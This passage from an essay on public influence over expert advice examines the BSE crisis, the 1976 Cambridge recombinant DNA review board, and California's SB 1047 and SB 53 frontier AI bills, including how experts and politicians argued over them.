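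The fullest account comes from the BSE Inquiry (2000). A judge, Lord Phillips, chaired it and sat with June Bridgeman, a former civil servant, and Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a geneticist. They read the government's files and questioned the ministers, officials and scientists involved, covering events up to the day of Dorrell's announcement.

### The Southwood report

The epidemic probably came from cattle feed containing the remains of other animals, and the government banned feeding protein from such remains to cattle and sheep from 18 July 1988. But farmers were still sending sick cattle to slaughter for food, and ministers were reluctant to pay for destroying them. The chief medical officer suggested asking outside experts. The zoologist Sir Richard Southwood led a working party of four distinguished scientists, none of whom specialised in this family of diseases. At their first meeting,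 in June 1988, they advised the government to destroy all cattle with visible symptoms, and it began doing so in August.

The working party's report came out on 27 February 1989. Its argument rested on scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that had been in Britain for over 200 years without a known human case. Southwood and his colleagues thought that BSE was probably scrapie in cattle and would behave the same way. They concluded that the risk to humans appeared remote and that it was "most unlikely that BSE will have any implications for human health". But they warned that the implications would be "extremely serious" if they were wrong, and that it might take a decade or more before anyone could give complete reassurance, because such diseases can incubate in people for many years.

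People had eaten sheep for two centuries without apparent harm from scrapie, which is strong evidence that scrapie does not endanger people. That history is evidence about BSE only if BSE came from scrapie and did not become more dangerous to people while passing through cattle. Researchers already knew that these diseases could change which species they infected after passing through a new host, and the inquiry eventually doubted that BSE had come from ordinary scrapie. The working party had made a reasonable guess on thin evidence and said so in its caveats.

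The experts had already softened their own message about vaccines. Manufacturers used material from cattle to make some vaccines, and injecting an infected product could be more dangerous than eating one. Farmers Weekly's *Health Dept played down BSE threat* (1999) reports that Southwood admitted the working party had played down this threat. Its members feared that a stronger warning would lead people to refuse established vaccines, and that some would die as a result. That may have been the right decision, but it was based on how the public would behave, and readers of the working party's report would have taken "remote" as a finding about cattle and disease.

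### How the caveats disappeared

A written answer in Hansard (1989) on 16 February stated that there was no evidence that BSE could be transmitted to humans. Ministers already had the report but had not published it. The statement was true, but it was almost no reason to think people were safe, because vets had known about BSE for little more than two years and a human case might take ten years or more to appear. Even if people were catching it, there would have been no evidence by then.

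Over the next four months the official wording changed as follows.

| Date in 1989 | Who | Risk to humans | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Southwood's working party | Remote, "most unlikely" to affect health | If wrong, "extremely serious" |
| 28 February, 10 March | Government statement, in Hansard (Lords) and Hansard (Commons) | The same | If wrong, "serious" |
| 4 April | Donald Thompson, junior agriculture minister, in Hansard | "Most unlikely" | Nothing |
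| 13 June | John MacGregor, agriculture minister, in Hansard | "Remote" | Further precautions were a matter of "extreme prudence" |

Thompson's April answer, five weeks after publication, left out the warning altogether. Ron Davies, a Labour MP, had asked whether the minister had assessed the danger from cattle that were incubating BSE but did not yet look ill. Thompson gave only Southwood's general conclusion, which did not answer the question. These cattle were the largest gap in the government's precautions. The disease takes about five years to show in cattle, and farmers send most of them to slaughter younger than that, so for every sick cow that officials destroyed, others with the infection were going into the food supply. Southwood's group had used "extremely" to describe the consequences of being wrong, but by June MacGregor was using "extreme" to describe the government's caution.

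The caveat could have been dropped without anyone planning it. A minister who is asked whether beef is dangerous wants a short answer such as "most unlikely", while adding "extremely serious if we are wrong" would lead people to ask what he is doing about it. Officials who draft replies also tend to copy wording that a minister has already approved, so once a caveat is left out, later replies are likely to omit it too. People keep repeating the estimate because they take it to be the finding and the caveat to be modesty. But a decision needs both, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disease that kills a million people justifies substantial precautions in slaughterhouses. Someone who hears only the "one in a thousand" will not see why those precautions are needed.

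Repetition also made a single judgement sound like a consensus. For years ministers, government vets and the meat trade all cited the Southwood report, and the inquiry found that people came to treat a provisional opinion as established science. Many of those citing the report were blind followers in Goldman's sense, so their agreement added no evidence for its opinion.

Early signs suggested that the opinion needed to be reconsidered. The working party had predicted that a total of 17,000 to 20,000 cattle would fall ill. The count passed 20,000 before the end of 1990 and eventually reached about 180,000. This didn't prove that BSE could infect people, but any newspaper reader could see that the prediction was wrong and that the group's understanding of the disease was flawed. In May 1990, vets also found a similar disease in a pet cat. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so the comparison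 with sheep looked weaker.

Official reassurance became more emphatic. The new agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras, and the chief medical officer declared that everyone could safely eat beef. By then the government had a real argument for this, because in November 1989 it had banned the brain, spinal cord and other risky organs of all but the youngest cattle from human food. The argument was that beef was safe because slaughterhouses removed the dangerous parts, but the inquiry found that the public took the reassurance to mean that BSE could not hurt people. Many of the people whose job was to remove those parts understood it the same way.

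### Slaughterhouses and research

The offal ban was the most important protection for people who ate beef, and it went further than the working party had recommended. The inquiry gave MacGregor credit for it but thought the government had presented it in a way that hid its importance. The ban depended on workers removing every piece of spinal cord while splitting carcasses at speed, and on meat inspectors employed by several hundred local councils. Any cord left behind could end up in mechanically recovered meat, the paste that machines strip from bones for cheap burgers and sausages. The government's BSE advisers considered this danger in 1990 and saw no need for further rules if slaughterhouses removed the cord properly.

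Nobody checked that assumption well until 1995, when a new national Meat Hygiene Service took over from the councils and government vets began making unannounced visits. The vets found failings in nearly half of the slaughterhouses. That December, six years after the offal ban, the government banned the recovery of meat from cattle backbones.

The BSE crisis provides some evidence of crowding out. The inquiry, which heard from many of the people involved, concluded that the belief that BSE was no threat to people had affected how rigorously officials and the trade applied the precautions. It also found that the government had not told those enforcing the rules that lives might depend on them. But the inquiry could not compare these slaughterhouses with others that had received a franker message, and some would have applied the precautions poorly anyway, because the work was fiddly and councils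 were short of inspectors. The evidence is stronger within government. The two departments that received the Southwood report did not examine its reasoning thoroughly, and for years they treated it as settling what precautions were necessary. Civil servants could have asked why the Southwood group worried much more about visibly sick cattle than about infected cattle without symptoms, but they mostly left the matter to the experts.

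The effect on research is harder to establish. The ministry assumed for years that a cow had to eat a large dose to catch BSE, which made small leaks of banned material into cattle feed seem tolerable. The experiment that tested this began only in 1992, and showed that one gram of infected brain was enough. One can infer that a more worried ministry would have run it sooner. Southwood, in *Too secret...too late*, complains that research started too late, that the ministry was anxious to keep it in-house, and that the ministry interpreted scientific advice too optimistically. He had a reason to blame the ministry's interpretation, since the inquiry also criticised his own report, but the parliamentary record supports him on this point.

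Other research went ahead despite the reassurance. In 1990 the government set up a surveillance unit in Edinburgh to look for unusual cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, the older human illness that vCJD resembles. That unit recognised the ten cases behind the announcement of March 1996, and the inquiry thought the unit had reached its conclusion as early as anyone reasonably could.

No one can say how many people died because the precautions were badly enforced. Southwood doubts that any death can ever be traced to the failures after 1989, because the victims may have eaten infected meat before the offal ban, when nobody had to remove the offal.

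### What the inquiry concluded about the reassurance

The inquiry did not find that ministers had lied. They believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist reaction. The inquiry also rejected the charge that the agriculture ministry had a policy of favouring farmers over consumers, although Southwood thought the ministry too inclined to be lenient with industry. Most of those responsible came out of the report with credit. Yet according to the Health Foundation's summary, the inquiry judged the campaign of reassurance a mistake that had left the public feeling betrayed.

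The problem was harder to catch because officials believed their own reassurances. An official who believes a claim lacks the fear of being found out that a liar may have, so he has no reason to check it again and will see critics as frightening people for no purpose. The inquiry therefore recommended that the government take reasonable precautions even against unlikely risks and be open with people about what it did not know, rather than calling for more honest officials.

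### The MMR vaccine

Dismissing all official reassurance can also mislead the public, as happened in Britain soon after the BSE crisis with a vaccine. In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described in *The Lancet* twelve children with bowel symptoms and developmental disorders. The parents of eight of them linked the onset to the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The paper acknowledged that it had not proved a link. But Wakefield told a press conference that parents should be able to choose separate vaccines, and within a few years much of the press was reporting a live scientific dispute. The paper's caveat was lost, as the caveat attached to official reassurance about BSE had been in 1989.

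The Department of Health correctly insisted that MMR was safe, but coverage among two-year-olds in England fell from 92% in 1995–96 to 80% in 2003–04, well below the roughly 95% needed to stop measles from spreading. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008, and in 2006 a 13-year-old boy became the first person in Britain to die of acute measles since 1992. Some parents who distrusted the vaccine brought up BSE when researchers interviewed them. The beef affair probably made some difference, but nobody has measured how much it mattered compared with years of frightening headlines. When Tony Blair declined in 2001 to say whether his baby son had been given MMR, many people wrongly concluded that the boy had not, although after the Gummer episode a politician's child was poor evidence of safety or danger.

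To a parent in 2001, the reassurances about beef and MMR would have sounded alike, since each came from a government doctor and dismissed a danger that the newspapers took seriously. But researchers with no connection to the British government could test the one about MMR, because millions of children in many countries had received the vaccine and those researchers held the medical records. In 2002 Kreesten Madsen and colleagues published a study of 537,303 Danish children, about four-fifths of them vaccinated. The vaccinated children were no more likely to have autism than the rest. A study of that size would almost certainly have detected a doubling of the risk, though it could have missed an effect confined to a very few children.

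Wakefield's claim fared badly under the same scrutiny. In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer revealed that Wakefield had received money through a lawyer preparing to sue the vaccine's manufacturers. *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper in 2010, and Britain's medical regulator struck him off the medical register.

A useful test of any reassurance is whether someone would have found out by now if it were false. Reassurance about MMR passed this test, more clearly each year, but reassurance about BSE in 1989 did not, because the disease was too new and its incubation period too long, as the Southwood report noted. Ministers offered the experts' standing in place of evidence that did not yet exist. From 1990 onwards, they could have published the results of regular surprise inspections alongside their claim that slaughterhouses were removing the dangerous parts of carcasses. The results would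 have disproved the claim years earlier, while tightening the rules could still have done some good.

Evidence that anyone can check does not restore trust quickly. Most parents will never read a Danish cohort study, and MMR vaccination coverage took about a decade to recover.

### Reforms and the five tests

Some of the reforms came before the inquiry finished. The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000 and took over food safety from the agriculture ministry, which also promoted farming. The agency's board meets in public, and the law allows it to publish its advice to ministers. The government abolished the agriculture ministry in 2001. The government's BSE committee began to hold open meetings, and under a new code of practice, scientific advisory committees were to publish their papers and explain their uncertainties.

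The government's statement on the inquiry's report, recorded in Hansard's *BSE Inquiry Report* (2000), shows the change. The agency's chairman had advised that the report created no immediate need for new food safety measures. This was another expert reassurance, but he planned to discuss it at the next public meeting of the agency's review of BSE controls, where people who disagreed could hear his reasons.

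On the five tests of influence, the public did poorly between 1989 and 1996. The government chose the question for Southwood's group. Outsiders saw the published report but not the doubts about vaccines or, for years, the state of the slaughterhouses. Consumers had no regular way to be heard before decisions were made. MPs could demand an answer, as Davies did, but a minister could fulfil the duty to answer by quoting an expert's conclusion on a different point. People could stop buying beef, and in 1990 many did, as did a number of schools. The government took notice but responded mainly with more reassurance.

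The reforms let the public see more and be heard before the agency advised ministers. The agency also has to explain its advice in public, but it still sets its own agenda, and ministers can still overrule it. In 2002 it began reviewing the 1996 rule that kept cattle over thirty months old out of human food, with consumer groups, farmers and relatives of vCJD victims taking part. In July 2003 its board recommended replacing the rule with testing. Ministers, now more cautious than the agency, kept the rule until November 2005.

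## Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976: residents review genetic research

In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide what to do about a proposed genetic research laboratory. It referred the question to a group of residents that included a nun, a structural engineer and a former mayor.

Harvard wanted the laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists put DNA from one organism into another. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes that left sticky ends, so a piece from one species could join a piece from another. A researcher could splice an animal gene into a small ring of DNA and put the ring into a bacterium, which copied the gene whenever it divided. Scientists hoped to use the method to learn how genes work, and perhaps to make drugs such as insulin cheaply.

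The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Critics feared that bacteria carrying a tumour virus's genes, a toxin or new antibiotic resistance would escape in a worker's body or down a drain, and then multiply. Nobody knew how likely this was. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers worldwide to postpone the experiments that looked most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* lists these as experiments involving animal tumour viruses and those that made bacteria more toxic or drug-resistant.

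### Asilomar

The committee also called for an international meeting, which took place on 24–27 February 1975 at a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). About 140 people came, most of them biologists. The historian Scheffler (2025) points out in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that by then the main question had shifted from whether the research should go ahead to under what conditions. The participants ranked experiments by estimated danger and matched each rank to a level of containment.

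The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal sponsor of biomedical research, turned this scheme into detailed guidelines, which it released on 23 June 1976. Physical containment ran from P1, the least strict, to P4. P3 laboratories restricted entry and kept air pressure low so that air would not leak out. P4 laboratories added air locks, showers and treatment of all waste. The guidelines also graded biological containment. A host rated EK2, for example, was a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survived outside the laboratory.

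The scientists had warned about the dangers of their own work, and many took the rules seriously. The biochemist Maxine Singer, one of Asilomar's organisers, described researchers destroying material that the Asilomar recommendations had allowed but the NIH guidelines prohibited. Her talk appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977).

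But most of the people who wrote the rules wanted to do the experiments or had colleagues who did. No one from the Boston chapter of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, attended Asilomar, and the group sent an open letter demanding public participation. In a later statement to the U.S. House of Representatives, it argued that those at risk must share in the decision, and that scientists too easily persuade themselves that their own work is the most important kind. It wanted the research confined to a few isolated laboratories in thinly populated areas. The Asilomar rules barely addressed where laboratories were or who lived near them, because they treated safety as a matter of what happened inside.

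Other critics thought safety was too narrow a subject and wanted a debate about how people would eventually use the power to alter genes. Singer agreed that this debate should happen and should include more people than the technical one, but thought scientists could take responsibility for applications only after acquiring the knowledge. By then, however, the technique would already exist, and it would be too late for anyone who opposed developing it to prevent that.

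### Harvard's laboratory and the council hearings

Harvard planned a P3 laboratory inside an existing biology building. In February 1976, it announced a public meeting in the classified advertisements of a local newspaper. The notice described a renovation for work on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people came. But several Harvard biologists objected to the plan, and a Boston weekly reported the dispute on 8 June. The article quoted the chairman of Harvard's biohazards committee, who asked why anyone should talk only about Cambridge when an escaped organism would concern the whole world. The city manager saw no need to get involved because nobody had raised a health issue.

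Mayor Alfred Vellucci had picked fights with Harvard for years and once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking. He called hearings for 23 June and 7 July. In the recording excerpted in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he told Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. He asked the dean of Harvard's public health school how he would feel if the laboratory were in Brookline, where the dean lived. The dean said he would sympathise with the mayor's position. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and Berg wrote to Vellucci, according to *A Controversy On Tape*.

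At the second hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. Some later accounts, including Scheffler's, describe a halt to all recombinant DNA work in the city, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written within months of the vote, complains that lower-level experiments were continuing at Harvard and MIT. The group wanted all the work stopped, so it is unlikely to have overlooked a total ban. *Current Opinion* also complains that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers on both sides. The council later extended the moratorium, which lasted until February 1977.

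### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

The council asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. Some people had urged him to mix supporters and opponents with neutral citizens, but he expected the partisans to spend their time lobbying the neutrals. Others wanted a panel of biologists. He rejected that too, since the scientists disagreed among themselves and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. Sullivan (1976), in a letter to the council dated 6 August, named nine residents instead:

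- the city's health commissioner, as chairman
- a doctor certified in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse who was also a social worker
- a nun who was secretary to a Catholic hospital's board of directors
- a structural engineer
- a businessman and former mayor, Daniel Hayes
- a former city councillor
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
- Sheldon Krimsky, who ran a programme in urban and environmental policy at Tufts University

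Sullivan picked the board members himself rather than by lottery. None of them did genetics research, but they were not a random sample of Cambridge residents. Four worked in health care, two had held elected office, and Krimsky was sympathetic to Science for the People, according to Scheffler. By the time the board reported, it had eight members, and Hayes was its chairman.

Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board could request laboratory designs and reports from the universities' safety committees, take questions from residents and, with his approval, hire scientific consultants. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, then deliberated for 25 hours. The members questioned scientists on both sides and ran the proceedings like a jury trial.

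They also borrowed a standard of proof from the courts, requiring that the research be safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". Nobody could have met that standard because, as Singer acknowledged in March 1977, scientists could not accurately describe the probability or nature of the hazards. The board approved the research anyway, with extra precautions, so in practice it must have been deciding how much doubt the city should accept.

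The board sent its findings to the health commissioner on 21 December 1976, and the council received them in January. The board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead. It considered the "philosophical issues" raised by genetic engineering beyond its charge, but insisted that scientists should not settle the balance of risks and benefits among themselves.

City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city and wrote the board's additional conditions into law. Institutions had to:

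- write a safety manual and train all laboratory staff
- include on their biohazards committees a technician and a community representative with no ties to the institution
- use a host of at least EK2 grade in every P3 experiment
- check that the host strain was pure and test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics
- try to detect whether host organisms were surviving in laboratory workers, including in their intestines
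- investigate unusual illnesses among workers and report them to the health commissioner

The ordinance banned experiments that needed stricter containment than P3 with EK2. It also created a Cambridge Biohazards Committee to review proposals and visit laboratories. The committee had to approve any NIH decision to move a type of experiment to a lower containment level before the change applied in Cambridge. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the commissioner could close their premises. The council passed the ordinance 9–0 on 7 February 1977. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci voted for it only after his own proposal for a complete ban had failed, and that he filed an affidavit to record his opposition.

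### Whether the residents judged well

Scientists on both sides admired the board. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, thought it had educated itself well and shown sober judgement. According to Dalton in *DNA, Eventually*, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, was also impressed. Singer said the report "must surely quiet doubts about the ability of the lay public" to handle complex technical issues. Praise from the losing side is fairly strong evidence that the process was fair, but weaker evidence that the conclusion was right, since Wald and Meselson could not both have been right about the danger.

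The board left their dispute largely unresolved and looked for precautions that would help if the pessimists were right and impose little burden if they were wrong. This was a more manageable task for people without a biology degree. The EK2 condition shows how well the members understood the subject. Hayes explained that they expected the NIH to let some P4 experiments move down to P3 laboratories, and wanted another barrier if that happened. They had taken the idea from a University of Michigan study, but one can ask little more of a lay panel than to recognise a good idea in someone else's report.

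The board may have underestimated how much its requirements would hinder research. Hayes thought EK2 hosts would give researchers little trouble, but Meselson thought the combination strict enough for P4 work and doubted that any other NIH-funded site used it. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist who had helped to organise Asilomar, complained to his provost that Cambridge forbade experiments that the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." The board was proud that sympathy for researchers who might lose grants or leave the city had played no part in its deliberations. That made it independent of the universities, but it also gave its members little reason to ask how much a month's delay would matter.

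The board members did not decide purely on technical grounds either. Waddell (1990), in *The role of Pathos in the decision-making process*, argues from the board's experience that emotional appeals play a vital part in science policy. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument and the existing data on their side. Goldman warned that polish is poor evidence of expertise. But a witness who must answer questions from a doctor and an engineer has fewer chances to rely on polish alone than one giving a speech.

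It is hard to draw lessons from the board, mainly because the danger turned out to be much smaller than people had feared. After a decade of experiments in thousands of laboratories, nobody had demonstrated a hazard. A careless panel, or one that Harvard had won over, would have let the research proceed just as a careful one would. Testing whether residents can spot a real danger would require a case where one existed.

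### Research after the ordinance

The moratorium delayed Harvard very little, because its new laboratory would not have been ready before May 1977. The Harvard Crimson's *Behind the Genetics Controversy* (1978) reported that the laboratory was only about to open in October 1978. MIT lost more time because it already had P3 laboratories. Harvard biologists moved some work to borrowed bench space at MIT and at Cold Spring Harbor in New York. The chemist Walter Gilbert, fearing delays under the city's rules, took important cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory. The councillor Barbara Ackermann had opposed a ban because she predicted that if scientists could not work in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

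Cambridge nevertheless became a centre of biotechnology and now has more than 250 biotech companies, according to Distillations. Actors restaged the first hearing in the same room for its fiftieth anniversary, and GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) credited the 1976 hearing with paving the way for the industry.

Scheffler's research in company records supports a more limited version of this. When Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, it wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. Its finance chief acknowledged that Cambridge had stricter rules than the rest of the country, but he preferred them to the uncertainty in neighbouring towns, where the dispute over regulation was still to come. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville, where 200 residents came to a meeting about its plans and the aldermen refused a permit.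 After a further dispute it opened in Boston, then settled in Cambridge in 1982. By 2024, ninety communities in the area had their own rules.

A company can therefore be better off with known rules than with none. But companies came to Cambridge mainly for its universities, and an equally famous industry grew up around San Francisco, where Genentech chose its site partly to avoid local regulation. The Cambridge ordinance did not prevent a boom, though it probably influenced whether some laboratories were inside or outside the city.

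The oversight proved fragile. By the spring of 1979 the Biohazards Committee had lost so many members that its chairman warned it would soon no longer be properly constituted. In 1980 enquiries by Biogen revealed that another ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules two years earlier, so residents who thought the city's law protected them were mistaken. Harvard and MIT still had to follow the NIH guidelines as a condition of their federal grants, but a private company did not.

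### The power to refuse

The council reactivated the review board that November to study commercial manufacture (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The board found that century-old wooden sewers near Biogen's site leaked into basements, and Biogen promised to sterilise its waste before releasing it. The company accepted inspections and fees but resisted having to get a new permit every year. The council passed a revised ordinance 8–1 in April 1981. After a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in June 1982, the company's president sampled water from the sewers and answered the city's questions.

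He probably would not have done so for a body that could only write a report. Harvard had satisfied its obligations in February 1976 with a classified advertisement. Four months later its professors were explaining themselves to a packed council chamber, because the city had legal power over threats to public health and the mayor, Vellucci, was clearly willing to use it. Publicity and divisions among the scientists also mattered. Vellucci might never have heard of the plan without the dissenting biologists at Harvard.

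Those dissenters are also a reason for caution about copying the arrangement. Cambridge was a city of about 100,000 people with two major universities, so a board could easily find local expert witnesses on either side. It was also regulating buildings within its own borders. A frontier AI model can harm people far from where a company trained it, and the company can train the next one somewhere else, so a city's veto would be less effective.

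Local officials also have their own interests. By 1982 Cambridge badly needed tax revenue and jobs. Vellucci privately told the Genetics Institute's chief executive that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company in the city. No residents came to object to Biogen's expansion that year. They may have been satisfied by then, or they may have thought the decision had already been made.

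On the five tests of influence, the board did much better than British consumers during the BSE crisis. The city, not Harvard, set the question, although Sullivan's wording left out the ethics of altering genes. Members saw material from both sides and could ask for the universities' plans and safety reports, but could not compel anyone to hand them over. They heard the evidence while the disputed experiments were on hold, so their advice arrived in time.

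The council had no formal duty to answer the board, but it adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations. In a later case about chemical weapons research in Cambridge, the state's highest court held that local health authorities need not give reasons for their regulations, which leaves a researcher who loses with little to argue against. The board could only advise on whether to stop the research, but the council could have stopped it, and everyone present knew this during the four months of residents' questions. The committee that the ordinance created still oversees this work as the Cambridge Biosafety Committee, under the code published in Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022).

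## California's frontier AI bills: expert advice, a veto and a new law

In 2024, AI researchers disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and named three experts to help the state find a better approach. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill. On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed a weaker bill, SB 53, and credited the experts' report. In 1976, when biologists disagreed about genetic research, the Cambridge city council had instead asked a group of residents to look into it.

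### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, and the legislature passed it in late August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered companies that spent more than $10 million adapting such a model with large amounts of further training.

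The bill covered "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model's actions that would be a serious crime if a human committed them. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

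Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a redacted safety protocol. Before releasing the model, it would have had to test for critical harms and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, who could have sued for penalties or asked a court to order the developer to stop.

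The bill's strongest provision would have banned a developer from releasing a model, or using it internally, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a critical harm. The bill did not specify how large a risk had to be to count as unreasonable. The developer would have judged this first, and a court could have overruled it after considering, among other things, how the company's precautions compared with its competitors'. Courts make similar judgements about other dangerous products, but companies would have been unsure in advance where the limit was.

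The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. The speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two AI academics, and a Senate committee would have appointed two people of any background. Members could not have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so the industry member would have had to come from a smaller firm.

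The board's job was to approve rules and guidance that a state agency would draft each year. The rules would set how much computing power brought a model under the law and how auditors should work, and the guidance would cover preventing harm. The board could not have approved or blocked a particular model.

### The experts' arguments

The bill divided the AI industry, and Fortune (2024) reported in July that some opponents had earlier called for regulation. Li, known in the press as the "godmother of AI", made the most widely cited case against it in a Fortune opinion article (Li, 2024). She argued that developers could not foresee every use of their models and would become defensive if the law held them liable for misuse. She also thought the shutdown requirement would devastate open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, because programmers would not build on a model that someone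 else might delete. Universities depend on open-source models for teaching and research.

Li wrote almost nothing in her article about how likely a catastrophe is. She complained that the bill did not address bias and deepfakes, and called its cost threshold arbitrary, but she did not dispute that AI could help someone build a weapon.

Two other prominent opponents did dismiss the danger. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called existential risk an illusion spread by a handful of think tanks, and predicted apocalyptic consequences for the industry if governments regulated research and development. Andrew Ng, who had founded Google's deep learning team and now ran an AI investment fund, had in 2015 compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His main argument against SB 1047 was that the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology,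 just as a motor can go into a blender or a bomb.

Ng's argument works well for most uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, where the danger depends on what the customer does. It works badly for biological weapons, because a chatbot that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is itself dangerous, and only its developer can test for that ability before release.

Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, answered Li in the same magazine nine days later (Bengio, 2024). He called the bill a "bare minimum" and pointed out that the shutdown duty applied only to models still under the developer's control, an exception written for open-source developers. The final text supports him on this point. He also thought that the $100 million threshold would spare startups and that companies should not "grade their own homework". This last argument was weaker than it sounds,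 because he acknowledged that the bill relied on developers to assess their own risks, although auditors would have checked how they did it.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, supported the bill in a statement included in Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He wrote that forty years earlier nobody, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would progress, and that the risks were "very real".

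| Expert | On the danger | On the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Almost nothing about catastrophe | It would hurt small developers, open source and universities |
| LeCun | Existential risk is an illusion | Regulating research would ruin the industry |
| Ng | Fears of runaway AI are far-fetched | Regulate applications, not the technology |
| Hinton | The risks are very real | A sensible balance, and the law needs "real teeth" |
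| Bengio | Waiting until much stronger open models are out would be too late | A light burden, and none for startups |

All five would rank near the top of Anderson's ladder of expertise in computer science, so the ladder does not help a novice choose between them. Much of what they argued about also fell outside computer science. Economists and lawyers are better placed to judge how programmers would respond to a liability rule, and biologists to judge how easily a novice could grow a pathogen.

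Their interests differed more. LeCun's employer released open models and opposed the bill, and Ng invested in AI companies. Li had founded World Labs, an AI startup that had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Hinton had left Google, and Bengio worked at a university and a research institute, though Wiener's office had helped place Bengio's article. These interests don't show who was right. World Labs was probably too small for the bill to cover, and Li had defended university research for years. But a reader who knew about the company might have given less weight to her warning about small developers.

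### How politicians used the experts

The California Chamber of Commerce summarised Li's article the day after it was published, in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. Eight members of Congress then urged Newsom to veto the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that they and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had sided with Li. Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". In *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely notes that the congressional letter prominently cited Li's article and that Pelosi described Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher". Neither the letter nor Pelosi mentioned World Labs, and Fortune did not mention it when it published Li's article.

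A voter who followed the news in August 2024 might have heard a leading scientist, the business lobby and nine members of Congress all say that the bill would damage open-source AI. If the politicians and the lobby took that claim from Li, the voter had heard only one expert's opinion, as with the Southwood report on BSE. The politicians may also have had other reasons to oppose the bill. Politico reported that Wiener might run for Pelosi's seat against her daughter, but Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections".

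Wiener cited experts in much the same way. His office called Hinton and Bengio the "godfathers of AI" and the two most cited AI researchers of all time. Citation counts for neural network research are weak evidence about whether a law should require annual audits.

Neither side had to say how much risk of catastrophe it would accept for a given amount of innovation. Bengio came closest to raising the question when he wrote that a democratic process should decide the threshold of risks and benefits for powerful open models. The bill had already passed a vote in an elected legislature, which is such a process.

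### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) explained the veto in a three-page message to the state Senate. He made three main criticisms of the bill, which depend on expertise to different degrees.

The first was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous". This technical prediction was sound, because the cost of training a model to a given level falls every year. The bill let the state agency change the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum rose only with inflation, so a cheap and dangerous model would not have been covered unless the legislature changed the law. Newsom worried that this would give the public "a false sense of security", a form of crowding out in which the law itself provides the reassurance. However, the veto left the expensive models unregulated too.

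The second criticism was that the bill ignored whether a company deployed a model in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". This resembles Ng's argument and has the same weakness, because someone seeking help with a weapon can use an ordinary chatbot.

Newsom's third criticism was about evidence. He refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning a study of what they can do and how quickly that is changing. He did not name any scientist or study that the bill's authors had ignored. Wiener said it was absurd to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend it.

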